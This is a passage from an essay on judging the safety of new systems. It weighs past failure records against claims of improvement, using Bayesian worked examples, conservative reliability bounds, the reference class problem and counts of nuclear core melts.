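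An earlier study, Fildes and Goodwin's *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), helps to explain the pattern. They collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain, interviewed the planners and sat in on their meetings. On average, the companies changed 75 percent of their forecasts. Many changes were tiny, as if planners wanted to show that they were doing their job. Large changes did better, probably because a planner who gets one wrong has to explain it to senior managers, and so tends to wait for a good reason to make one.

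The trouble with upward changes seems to have been optimism, often picked up from colleagues in sales and marketing. At the three companies other than the retailer, more than a third of them went in the wrong direction altogether. All the changes together cut the average percentage error at these companies by 3.6 points. If the planners had made only the downward ones, they would have cut it by more than 20. (The retailer's planners were often working out how much stock to hold in case of high demand, so it would be unfair to judge their figures as predictions of sales.)

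At one company, planners also refused to give the software any data more than three years old, because "back then the trends were different". Fildes and Goodwin found no sign that anyone had checked whether this was true. None of the four companies kept effective records of why planners had made each change, so they could not have counted how often a given reason proved right, as Meehl asked.

Lowering the estimated risk in a safety review is like raising a sales forecast, in that both changes are optimistic. If the pattern carries over, reviewers should be more suspicious of reasons to think a system is safer than its record than of reasons to think it is more dangerous. This is an analogy, since nobody in these companies was predicting accidents, but pressure from colleagues who want good news is common in both settings.

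Safety reviewers are in some ways worse placed than planners to learn from their decisions. A planner sees the results of hundreds of forecasts within weeks and still makes poor use of private information. A reviewer may approve systems for a whole career and see only one or two serious failures, perhaps years after the decision, which is too few to learn which reasons for confidence are good. When a system avoids failure by luck, approving it also feels the same as being right. Dawes and colleagues made a similar point about psychologists, who rarely check years later whether their diagnoses were correct.

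In other ways, reviewers have an advantage over planners. A planner cannot repeat a month to see what a promotion does, but an engineer can often recreate an old failure in a laboratory and test the new part against it. Reforms are also larger and less frequent than planners' routine adjustments, and large, well-founded adjustments were the ones that tended to work. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues note in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting* that human judgment can be extremely valuable when a disruptive change has made a model's fixed assumptions obsolete. The research on planners is therefore a strong warning about confidence based on someone's impression of a reform, but it has much less bearing on a reform that people have tested against the failure it is meant to prevent.

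### When new oversight is like a broken leg

The comparison with Professor Glotz makes new oversight look more effective than it is in one respect. A single obstacle, such as a broken leg, can keep him from the cinema because the trip needs many things to go right. But a serious failure needs only one thing to go wrong, and preventing one cause leaves the others in place. A single fact can therefore show that a system is dangerous much more easily than it can show that the system is safe. For example, an inspector who finds a crack in a pressure vessel can disregard the long record of success behind the proponent's case.

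Because the new design has no battery, the regulator can set aside the 7 of 8 past failures that came from battery fires, but should keep the rest of the record. The eighth failure still gives a rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent. To lower the estimate to 1 percent, the developer would also have to explain why that failure could not happen again and show that whatever replaced the battery brings little danger of its own.

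Past battery fires can reasonably be set aside when judging a system without a battery if investigators know that the battery caused them, and did not merely treat it as the most likely cause. Removing the battery would then remove the cause, so the remedy does not depend on anyone noticing a warning or following a procedure. An outsider can open the casing and confirm that there is no battery inside. Every system that caught fire had a battery, so the record contains no case in which this remedy was in place and failed.

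When the danger remains and a new safeguard is meant to control it, the case for setting the record aside depends more on testing. A sensor that shuts down an overheating battery could give a regulator a nearly decisive reason to set aside the record of past fires if engineers had overheated many batteries of the type that burned, under the same conditions, and the sensor had stopped the fire nearly every time. The regulator would also want someone other than the developer to have run or repeated the tests.

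A new review board is a much weaker reason to set the record aside. Whether it prevents a fire depends on what its members notice and whether managers listen to them, and no inspection can establish either in advance. Some of the systems that failed probably had review boards too. The board may well make failure less likely, and its members may in time build a record of catching faults that others missed. Until they do, having a board justifies lowering the estimated risk of failure somewhat, but not abandoning the base rate.

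## The case for starting from the record and adjusting it

People who start from the record and adjust it would lower the regulator's 20 percent estimate of failure in response to a new review board, a sensor or a test result. How far they should lower it depends on how much more common that evidence is among systems that later succeed than among those that later fail.

Suppose that 1,000 new systems are like the 40 in the regulator's record, so 200 of them will fail seriously and 800 will not. Developers announce new oversight for 80 percent of the systems that will fail and 90 percent of the rest. Every system then takes a demanding test. The pass rate is 20 percent for the systems that will fail and 90 percent for the rest.

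| Systems | Will fail | Will succeed | Risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 800 | 20 percent |
| With an announcement | 160 | 720 | 18 percent |
| With an announcement and a pass | 32 | 648 | 5 percent |

Like a developer's claim to be different, the announcement hardly matters, because bad systems usually come with one too. The test matters a great deal, because most bad systems fail it. This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability:

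odds of failure after the evidence = odds before × (share of failures with the evidence ÷ share of successes with it).

The odds of failure start at 200 to 800, or 0.25. Multiplying by 0.8 ÷ 0.9 for the announcement and by 0.2 ÷ 0.9 for the test gives odds of 0.049, or a probability of 4.7 percent.

Both rival positions are extreme cases of this rule. Someone who stays at 20 percent assumes that bad systems show the evidence about as often as good ones, which is nearly true of the announcement. Someone who sets the record aside assumes that bad systems almost never show it, which may be true when the evidence is that a system lacks the battery that caused most past fires.

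Anyone who accepts the 5 percent risk for a system that passes the test should also accept the risk calculated from the same figures for a system that fails. Of the 880 systems with an announcement, 200 fail the test and 128 of those are bad, so the risk after a failure is 64 percent. A developer cannot fairly claim full credit for passing the test if they would have explained away a failure.

The percentages are hard to find. The regulator could ask engineers to rebuild the 8 systems that failed and put them through the new test. If 7 of them fail it, her best guess is that one bad system in eight would pass, but with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anything from almost none to about half. A pass leaves a risk of 3 percent if the share is one in eight, and 11 percent if it is half.

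Further tests help most when they look for different faults. If a second test had the same pass rates as the first and caught bad systems independently of it, passing both would reduce the risk to about 1 percent, the inside view's original figure. But if the second test looked for much the same faults, most of the bad systems that passed the first would also pass the second. If 80 percent did, the risk would fall only from 4.7 to 4.2 percent.

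### How people misjudge the strength of evidence

A regulator who reads the evidence and adjusts by feel may move too far in response to weak evidence and not far enough in response to strong evidence, as people tend to do. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) found this pattern in abstract experiments, a more realistic experiment, sports betting and financial markets.

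In the simplest experiment, 500 people saw one card drawn from one of two decks and estimated the chance that it came from each. One deck had more spades and the other had more diamonds. When the decks were nearly alike, a single card was very weak evidence, but Augenblick and colleagues found that participants treated it as about twice as strong as it was. When at least two thirds of each deck was its main suit, participants treated the card as weaker evidence than it was. The pattern held in a second experiment in which one deck was more likely than the other to be the source before the card was drawn, just as success is more likely than failure in the regulator's record.

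The announcement in the regulator's example is about as informative as a card drawn from decks with a 53 percent majority suit, and the test is about as informative as one from decks with an 82 percent majority. So people would probably overreact to the announcement and underreact to the test. The error from one announcement is trivial. A typical participant, on the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their data, would lower their estimate from 20 percent to 17.4 percent instead of the correct 18.2 percent.

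The error grows when a developer offers many weak reasons for confidence. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each as weak as the announcement, should lower the estimated risk from 20 percent to about 7 percent, but someone who misjudged each of them to the same degree would arrive at about 4 percent. A developer's reasons are also rarely independent. A company that sets up a review board is likely to write a new safety policy and hire a head of safety too, so the correct estimate is probably well above 7 percent.

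The participants in these experiments weren't judging safety cases, and the pattern has exceptions. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, argue that people who overlook several features of a problem at once can overreact to strong evidence as well as weak. So a regulator can't simply correct her first impression by a fixed amount. It is safer for her to write down the two percentages for each piece of evidence, so that other people can dispute them.

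### Combining the record with a model

Cost forecasters have used the same approach. In *Reference Class Forecasting: Resolving Its Challenge to Statistical Modeling* (2014), Robert Bordley estimated the healthcare costs of an employee benefit fund by starting from a reference class and updating it with a statistical model of the fund. The combined forecast had a smaller error than either the record or the model alone. This evidence is encouraging but limited because, as Cantarelli and colleagues note in their review, Bordley used simulated decisions, not data from real projects.

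Suppose that similar projects overran by 40 percent on average, give or take 20 points, and that a detailed model of the new project predicts an overrun of 10 percent, give or take 10 points. The usual formula for a hybrid forecast weights each forecast by one over the square of its error, so the model counts four times as much as the record. The combined forecast is an overrun of 16 percent, give or take about 9 points.

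This compromise works only if the model is as accurate as its builders think. If models of this kind have typically missed by 30 points, the record should count for more, and the combined forecast rises to 31 percent. The weight given to the inside view should therefore depend on how accurate similar inside views have been, much as Meehl wanted someone to count how often clinicians were right about their exceptions.

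Cantarelli and colleagues describe many other hybrids. One method updates the forecast with the project's own results as work proceeds. In a study of Saudi infrastructure, a model built from a survey of project managers did better than the record alone. Salling and colleagues built a series of decision models around reference class forecasts, but none of their studies showed that the combination was an improvement.

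Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model combination and adjustment*, recommends a similar procedure, in which the forecaster makes a preliminary prediction from several reference classes and then adjusts it with inside information. The procedure is meant for cases where neither the inside view nor the outside view is likely to be very accurate. Most new technologies are such cases, because their precedents are imperfect and nobody fully understands their designs.

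### Confidence that the new system is no worse

Engineers who replace an old system often know its record well but know little about the replacement, except that it ought to be better. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows what these engineers can safely conclude. One of its examples is the emergency system that shuts down a nuclear reactor when it gets too hot. Suppose the old system fails with a known probability *p* each time the reactor needs it. The engineers' *confidence in improvement*, *c*, is the probability that the new system is no worse than the old one.

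To find the highest failure probability that fits these two numbers, they take the worst version of each possibility. With probability *c* the new system is no worse, and the worst it can then be is exactly as bad as the old one, so it fails with probability *p*. With probability 1 − *c* it is worse, and nothing the engineers know rules out that it fails every time. Its expected probability of failure is therefore at most

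*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × 1 = 1 − (1 − *p*) × *c*.

The table shows this bound for an old system that fails once in 1,000 demands (occasions when it has to act), so *p* = 0.001. The last two columns apply the same method after the new system has handled some demands without failing.

| Confidence in improvement | Bound before any tests | After 10 demands without failure | After 100 demands without failure |
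|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.0028 | 0.0012 |
| 0.99 | 0.011 | 0.0014 | 0.0010 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

Before testing, if engineers are 95 percent sure that the new system is no worse than the old one, the lowest failure rate they can promise is 51 times the old rate. Almost all of that comes from their 5 percent of doubt. A small doubt about the replacement matters more when the old system was more reliable.

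These figures are upper bounds because they assume that a failed improvement would produce a shutdown system that never works, which nobody expects. If the engineers thought that a failed replacement would fail ten times as often as the old system, their own estimate at 95 percent confidence would be no more than about 0.0015. But if a critic accepts only *p* and *c*, the lowest figure they can defend is the bound of 0.051.

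A few successful tests greatly tighten the bound because they rule out the worst possibilities. A system that fails every time can't pass even one test. After ten successes, the remaining possibility that raises the bound most is a system that fails about 9 percent of the time. Such a system fails often enough to matter but still has a better than one-in-three chance of passing all ten tests.

The bound never falls below 0.001, however long the run of successes, because a system that is "no worse" than the old one could be exactly as bad. Littlewood and colleagues consider this caution unhelpful. They suggest that engineers also state how likely it is that the old system has no faults, which can be a reasonable claim about simple software. In one of their examples, the engineers are 50 percent sure that the old system is faultless, 99 percent sure that it fails no more than once in 1,000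 demands, and 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse. After 10,000 demands without a failure, the bound is about 0.00004.

The same reasoning applies to the regulator's 20 percent. If she is 90 percent confident that a new system is no worse than its predecessors, and knows nothing else about it, her bound is 28 percent. Complete confidence would lower it only to 20 percent. To guarantee anything lower, she needs evidence of how much better the new system is, and a developer doesn't provide that by showing only that the system meets the old standard.

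This method belongs to a family called *conservative Bayesian inference*. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a probability for every possible failure rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that people rarely have evidence for that much detail, and that the details they make up can determine the result when tests produce few or no failures. In the conservative version, people state only what they can defend, such as 80 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and calculate the worst result consistent with that statement.

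### When the old record is too kind a starting point

Littlewood and colleagues also found that giving a new system the old system's record, then updating on the new system's tests, can be too optimistic. An engineer who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might mistake this method for a cautious one.

For example, suppose the old system was equally likely to be faultless or to have a fault that makes it fail on 10 percent of demands. The new version is just as likely to have the fault, but the fault now causes failure on only 2 percent of demands. Before any tests, the expected failure rate is 5 percent for the old version and 1 percent for the new one. Then the new version handles 50 demands without failing. A system that fails on 10 percent of demands would almost never do that, but one that fails on 2 percent would do it more than a third of the time. The new version's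 expected failure rate is now about 0.5 percent. Someone who had started from the old record would estimate 0.05 percent, about a tenth of the correct figure.

The improvement made failures rarer, but it also made the remaining fault harder to detect. The regulator's demanding test could have the same problem, because its 20 percent pass rate for bad systems comes from experience with older faults. If new oversight removes the obvious faults and leaves subtle ones, 60 percent of bad systems might pass. A system that passed would then have a 13 percent chance of being bad, instead of 5 percent, unless the oversight had also made bad systems less common.

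### Why a fix may not be an improvement

Engineers need good reasons for their confidence in improvement, since so much depends on it. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) examine several common reasons in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* and find room for doubt in each.

A developer may have built the new system with better methods and staff. That is a reason to expect better systems in general, but this one could still be much worse than those methods usually produce. The old system could also have been unusually good for the way it was built, especially if people kept it in service for years because it worked so well.

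Repairing a known fault sometimes introduces new ones, and occasionally leaves the system less reliable than before, even though repair seems safer because the rest of the system stays the same.

Adding an independent safety monitor is a stronger reason for confidence. If the monitor can trigger the safety action by itself, the new system fails only when both the old system and the monitor fail, so its failures should be a subset of the old system's. Salako and colleagues think this usually justifies very high confidence, although an added safeguard could conceivably make a system more dangerous in some cases.

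Littlewood and colleagues add that replacing a component with a more reliable one can still make the whole system worse, when the engineers' specification for the component does not match what the system needs. A change of surroundings can have a similar effect. The European rocket Ariane 5 reused a guidance unit that had a good record on Ariane 4, on the assumption that the new rocket would be no more demanding. The assumption was wrong, and the first Ariane 5 was lost in 1996.

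Salako and colleagues would estimate the doubt from how often similar changes have made things worse, treating past reforms as a reference class of their own. Even if no similar fix had ever made things worse, it would take about 3,000 of them to support 99.9 percent confidence. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no one who had put a figure on confidence in improvement, although safety rules for railways and medical devices rely on versions of the idea.

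For software repairs, they suggest 50 percent as a cautious figure, reasoning that programmers make things better more often than worse. For the reactor system above, this gives a useless bound of about 0.5 before testing, but a bound of about 0.004 after 100 demands without a failure. Where tests are cheap and realistic, a proponent may gain more by running another hundred tests than by arguing about how good the fix is.

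### Reusing evidence from an earlier setting

Tests are often expensive, so developers would like to count the experience they already have as evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) says that assessors usually either accept all the evidence from before a change or discard all of it. This resembles the wider dispute over the record, except that here the old evidence is favourable and the developer is the one who wants to keep it.

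Their example is a self-driving car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. Difficult conditions, such as rain and darkness, make up 14 percent of situations in the colder months and 9 percent in the warmer ones. The assessor is therefore 90 percent confident that the car will be no less safe in the warmer months. She is also 80 percent confident, for each period, that it fails in no more than 1 situation in 10,000. She wants to know how confident she can be that its failure rate in the warmer months is at most 1 in 1,000.

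With 200 summer trials and no failures, she can be at least 84 percent sure. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter trials raises this to about 90 percent. About 120 more summer trials would have the same effect, so each winter trial is worth about an eighth as much as a trial in the new setting. Further winter driving adds less and less, since it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

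The ratio of eight to one depends on inputs that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues chose to illustrate the method, and other inputs would give a different ratio. Still, the example shows that old evidence can be useful even when it is much weaker than new evidence, and that the discount can follow from assumptions both sides can inspect.

When accidents are rare, showing that a new technology is safe takes a lot of new evidence, even if old evidence is given generous weight. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. Suppose a company is already 90 percent confident that its cars are 100 times safer than that. Under the method Salako and colleagues use, it would still need about 75 million miles without a fatal accident to be 95 percent confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. A standard statistical test that ignored the company's prior confidence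 would require about 300 million.

Almost the only way to drive that far is to put the cars into service. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circle in which developers can resolve the uncertainty only by deploying, but cannot justify deploying while it is so large. The paper proposes relying on testing, rigorous engineering, feedback after deployment and a good safety culture. Those may well be sensible grounds for a decision, but much of the evidence about accident rates will come only after the public has begun to bear the risk.

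### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

Proponents can object that conservative Bayesian inference gives weight to absurd possibilities, and Salako and colleagues provide an example. In their model, a long run of safe operation by an old system at first increases confidence in the new one, but if the run is long enough, confidence starts to fall. This happens because the worst case includes the strange possibility that, if the old system is superb, the new one is just bad enough to miss its target. The longer the old system runs without failing, the more weight this possibility gets. Salako and colleagues expect readers to reject it because experience would rarely support such a belief.

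One reply is that the worst case is not meant to describe anyone's beliefs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that the assessor's beliefs are the limits she has set, and the worst case is only the most cautious reading of the evidence within those limits. As she adds detail, the conservative answer gets closer to the ordinary Bayesian one, so the method is only as pessimistic as her limited information requires.

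A proponent who finds the worst case absurd can explain why and offer evidence. In the reactor example, the bound at 95 percent confidence was 0.051 because a botched replacement might fail every time. If engineers could show that even a botched replacement would fail on no more than 10 percent of demands, the bound would drop to 0.006. The objection that "it could never be that bad" is a claim about the design that engineers can often test.

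Salako and colleagues warn, though, that an absurd worst case may lie at the edge of a range of plausible ones. An assessor should not exclude it just because she dislikes the result. If she can't say what is wrong with it, the problem may be with her evidence.

The objection is still partly right. Littlewood and colleagues accept that their bounds will sometimes be too cautious to use and that assessors may turn to more optimistic models. They suggest using the bound to check how strong those models' assumptions are, for instance by calculating how much confidence in improvement would be needed for the bound to give the same answer. If an optimistic forecast requires 99.9 percent confidence and the developer can support only 95 percent, the regulator knows that the disagreement is about how much confidence in improvement is justified.

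If the bound is below the risk she is willing to accept, she can approve the system without settling every dispute about it. If it is above that level, the evidence does not yet establish that the system is safe, though it doesn't show that the system is dangerous either. She may still decide to go ahead, but she can't describe that decision as cautious.

The worst-case calculation can also be too optimistic, because it relies on assumptions. The versions above assume that failures are independent, and Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from this can make a significant difference. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, also show that a calculation can look conservative and still be dangerously optimistic if the data leave out what kind of failure occurred. For example, a car's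 safety monitor might make four errors in 50,000 decisions. If the log doesn't separate false alarms from missed dangers, the assessor can't tell whether the car braked for no reason or failed to brake when it should have.

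## Which past cases should count

The regulator's 20 percent comes from the 40 deployments she chose to count. If the new system is a battery-powered medical device, she could compare it with other medical devices, other battery-powered products or the developer's earlier releases, and might find failure rates of 5, 20 and 40 percent respectively. A proponent and a critic who agree on every fact about the past can still disagree about the risk if they count different cases.

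### The reference class problem

The Victorian logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, in a passage that *John Venn on the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reproduces. If eight in ten men aged fifty live another eleven years, then John Smith, who is fifty, seems to have an 80 percent chance of reaching 61. But Smith belongs to many other groups. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024) includes Venn's example of a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption. An insurer could estimate his remaining years from all humans, all males, Englishmen of at least fifty or all consumptives, and would get a different answer each time.

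Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named reference classes, advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That advice doesn't help when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Reichenbach thought no formal rule could settle such cases, and the only remedy was to learn more about the members the two classes share. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem of choosing a class affects every major account of probability, so redefining the word doesn't avoid it.

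Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate the problem with a rodeo attended by 1,000 people, only 10 of whom paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts paid, and so did 2 of the 3 Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he paid is 1 percent if we count everyone, 90 percent if we count Scouts and 67 percent if we count Canadians. These figures are enough to show that Alfred paid, although Roth and Tolbert treat the three answers as a deadlock. Nine Scouts and two Canadians would make 11 payers, but only 10 people paid, so one payer must have been both a Scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is both. Information about the overlap between the classes resolves the case, as Reichenbach hoped it would. A regulator will rarely have figures that settle the question this way, but she can at least look for past devices that were both battery-powered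 and made by this developer.

People who make thousands of predictions can handle this problem better. Suppose a hospital has two models that fit its records equally well but disagree about many patients' chances of returning within 12 weeks. The hospital can check what happened to those patients, and at least one model will prove wrong about them on average. Roth and Tolbert show that statisticians can correct the faulty model and repeat the check until little disagreement is left. But the method requires many outcomes, and Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for a single prediction, such as the one a regulator has to make about a new kind of reactor or rocket.

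### Broad classes and narrow ones

Narrowing the class of past cases makes them more alike but leaves fewer of them. If 8 of 40 deployments failed, the base rate is 20 percent, and the true failure rate could plausibly be from 9 to 36 percent. If only 5 of the 40 share the new system's design, and one of those failed, the base rate is still 20 percent, but the plausible range is from under 1 percent to 72 percent.

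Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam measured this trade-off in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*. They asked project managers in Belgium and Italy which properties make projects comparable, then used the six best to build reference classes from 52 real projects. Using classes matched on only one property improved duration forecasts by an average of 2.2 percentage points and cost forecasts by 1.1 points. Matching on five properties raised these gains to 6.9 and 3.8 points, but adding the sixth reduced them to 6.6 and 3.2.

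Having similar cases therefore mattered more than having many cases, until the classes became very small. The peak at five may be a quirk of these 52 projects, since the drop afterwards is slight. The journal version, *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations* (2021), also warns that results become less reliable as classes shrink. Cantarelli and colleagues note that for rare technologies such as nuclear plants, there may never be enough cases for this kind of statistics.

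### Matching and weighting by data

With enough data, forecasters can test which similarities matter. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022) did this in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, using records of 21,808 American companies from 1950 to 2019. For each company, they found earlier companies that resembled it in one respect, such as size or profitability, and used the range of those companies' later growth as the forecast. They tried 27 characteristics and checked the forecasts against the companies' actual growth.

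Comparing companies by recent change in profit margin worked best for forecasting growth. The usual practice of comparing a company with others in its industry did worst over one, three and five years, and did better only over ten. Theising later matched companies on several characteristics at once and improved the results by 38 to 71 percent, depending on the length of the forecast.

This is a warning for safety disputes, where people usually choose a class by its label, such as "reactors" or "chatbots". The label may matter less than how much testing a system had or how fast its maker was expanding. But the evidence covers only sales, and the score measured only whether forecasts gave the right odds on average. A forecaster who always used all companies as the class could score well while telling investors little about any one company.

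Another approach keeps all the cases and gives the most similar ones more weight. In a formula,

weighted failure rate = sum of the weights of the failures ÷ sum of all the weights.

Suppose 10 of the regulator's 40 deployments closely resemble the new one and get a weight of 0.9 each, while the other 30 get 0.3 each. If one of the close cases and seven of the others failed, the weighted failure rate is (0.9 + 2.1) ÷ (9 + 9), or 17 percent. She has used every case and given more weight to the most relevant ones, but because the weights are uneven, the 40 cases provide only about as much information as 30 equally weighted cases would.

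Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer tested the idea on film revenues in *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (2012). According to *Deciding How to Decide* (Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke, 2013), ordinary filmgoers read short summaries of 19 new films and rated how similar each was to earlier ones. Averages of the earlier films' revenues, weighted by those ratings, were twice as accurate as forecasts from expert opinion and standard regression. Nineteen films is a small sample, but the raters needed no expertise and had no stake in the answer.

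Courtney and colleagues observe that executives naturally fix on the analogy that best supports what they already want to do. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* reports that a film studio's head typically used one comparison to forecast revenue and had never used more than two. In Lovallo and colleagues' other test, on private-equity investments, a whole reference class did better than a few analogies familiar to the investor.

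Weighting past cases by similarity brings a new risk, because anyone who knows which cases failed can call those cases dissimilar. Cantarelli and colleagues report advice to assemble a large pool of cases first and then select from it by stated criteria. A regulator could go further and have people rate the similarity of past deployments without knowing the outcomes.

### Core melts counted several ways

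A nuclear core melt happens when a reactor's fuel overheats, usually because cooling has failed. Few reactors have one, so operators calculate how often to expect it. According to *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021), analysts identify the combinations of faults that would damage the core and estimate how likely each fault is from the plant's operating and maintenance history.

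*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) puts the usual estimate between one core melt per 10,000 reactor-years and one per 100,000 (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Makers of newer designs calculate far lower rates. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, a page by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, cites one per 1.6 million for the French EPR and about one per 2 million for the American AP1000. In a fleet of 400 reactors, one per 10,000 reactor-years means a major accident every 25 years, and one per million means one every 2,500 years (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016, *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*).

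The record looks much worse. *General Conclusions*, a book chapter on nuclear risk, counts 11 melted cores in 14,400 reactor-years, or one per 1,300. *How Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, by Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, lists the kinds of core melts that went into such counts. They include accidents at gas-cooled reactors in Scotland and France in the 1960s, Three Mile Island in the United States (1979), Chernobyl in the Soviet Union (1986) and three reactors at Fukushima (2011). Some of these accidents released no radioactive material outside the plant.

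The table sorts the same 11 melted cores into narrower classes. The exposure figures are rough upper limits, based on a world total of about 440 reactors. Western light-water reactors, the type at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, account for only part of each total, so their true rates are higher than shown.

| Class, up to Fukushima | Melted cores | Accidents | Reactor-years (at most) | One melted core per | One accident per |
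|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All power reactors | 11 | 9 | 14,400 | 1,300 | 1,600 |
| All, after Three Mile Island | 6 | 4 | 14,000 | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| All, after Chernobyl | 4 | 2 | 11,000 | 2,800 | 5,500 |
| Western light-water reactors | 4 | 2 | 14,400 | 3,600 | 7,200 |
| Western light-water reactors, after Chernobyl | 3 | 1 | 11,000 | 3,700 | 11,000 |

Proponents of nuclear power are right that early reactors are a poor guide to later ones. Seven of the nine accidents, including Chernobyl, happened in roughly the first 3,400 reactor-years, or about one per 500. The next 11,000 reactor-years had two. Starting a new period just after a disaster makes that period look safer, but this effect is too small to explain a tenfold fall in the accident rate. A critic who applies a rate of one per 1,300 reactor-years to a modern reactor is largely measuring the technology of the 1950s and 1960s.

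Even the narrower classes provide evidence against the lower calculated accident rates. If Western light-water reactors had averaged one accident per 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of two or more by 2011 would have been at most 1 percent. At one per 10,000, it would have been around 40 percent, so the record is compatible with the most cautious calculations.

A proponent could narrow the class again, to Western reactors after Chernobyl, and find only one accident. Even a rate of one per 100,000 reactor-years would produce at least one accident in 11,000 reactor-years about 10 percent of the time, so a single accident would not refute that rate. But it is also compatible with a true rate as high as one per 2,000. Narrowing the class has made the calculation harder to disprove without providing much evidence for it.

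The unit of counting matters almost as much as the class of cases. After Fukushima, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry estimated that a severe accident might happen every 10 to 20 years, which SciTechDaily reported as 200 times more often than earlier estimates. According to a passage reproduced by WISE International, they counted four catastrophic meltdowns, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Treating Fukushima as one accident would have halved the rate. Counting it once is better for estimating how often to expect a disaster, because one tsunami disabled all three reactors.

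All these counts also stop just after a disaster, which makes the rate look higher. Reactors have since run for roughly another 6,000 reactor-years without a core melt. Including those would lower the post-Chernobyl rate for all reactors from one accident per 5,500 reactor-years to about one per 8,500.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports a different defence from specialists in these calculations. They argue that many of the studies cover only normal operation and faults that start inside the plant, so it is unfair to compare them with a record that includes tsunamis. This is a good defence of the method, but it also means that nobody should quote the results of those studies as the chance of a core melt from all causes, which is the figure a regulator needs.

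### How statisticians allowed for learning

Some nuclear experts say that no count of past accidents can work, because every reactor is unique and the industry changes its plants after each accident. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers face the same difficulty, since their clients also learn from accidents, but still find stable patterns in the losses. The statistician's job is to test whether the accident rate has changed and allow for any change.

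*Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (Raju 2016) examined whether learning could reconcile the industry's calculations with the record. It concluded that the record rules out the calculations with very high confidence, under any reasonable assumptions about how safety standards varied over time and between regions. The table supports this conclusion for figures like one per 100,000, but much less clearly for one per 10,000.

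In *How safe is nuclear power?*, Rose and Sweeting (2016) tried to measure the learning itself. They estimated one core-melt accident per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no learning, depending on the database. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no list of accidents, so they used lists from the Guardian and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. Their rate implies far fewer accidents than the 11 melted cores above, and leaving out early accidents would hide much of the improvement.

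Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's working paper (2012) gave recent years more weight than old ones, which is a natural way to allow for learning. Under this model, Fukushima raised the estimated risk of a core melt somewhere in the world in the following year by a factor of ten, though the reactors can hardly have become ten times more dangerous in a day. Such a model's estimate falls during long quiet periods and jumps after the next accident, so it would have been lowest in early 2011, just before Fukushima.

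Because there have been few core melts, Sornette and colleagues also counted smaller events. They used 99 nuclear incidents and accidents that had killed someone or caused at least $50,000 in damage. After Chernobyl, the rate of such events fell by about 70 percent, most likely because of new safety measures. But the events that still happened were about as likely as before to become very expensive.

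Wheatley and colleagues got a less comforting result from 174 events. They confirmed that accidents costing at least $20 million became rarer. The rate fell markedly around Chernobyl and has been roughly stable since. After about 1980, the median cost also fell, from $283 million to $77 million, but the largest accidents became much larger. Fukushima accounts for about 60 percent of the damage in the data. The researchers suggest that controls introduced after Three Mile Island may have suppressed small accidents while leading to occasional huge ones.

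That explanation is possible but far from established. The industry began to report more small events around then, which would lower the median even if nothing else changed. The researchers also chose 1980 as the dividing line partly because the data seemed to shift there, so their test (p = 0.015) overstates the evidence for a real change. They also estimated a 50 percent chance of an accident as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years. None occurred, but that is only weak evidence against their estimate.

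Their data do show why a fall in minor incidents is weak evidence about catastrophes. When one event can do more damage than all the others combined, a record that ends before such an event will make the technology look far less harmful than it is. A developer who reports fewer incidents since a reform has shown that something improved, but a regulator worried about the worst outcome needs separate evidence on how far an accident could spread.

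### Counting reforms instead of deployments

A proponent can answer all these counts by saying that the old cases lacked the new oversight. The most useful reply is for the regulator to collect cases in which people announced new oversight after a failure, instead of past deployments, and see how often the failure returned. These cases all had new oversight, so a lack of it can't explain the result.

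Nuclear engineers have already begun such a list, though for another purpose. Jukka Laaksonen, a vice president at the Russian reactor exporter Rusatom Overseas, gave a presentation on what the industry had learned, and Wheatley and colleagues repeat some of his examples:

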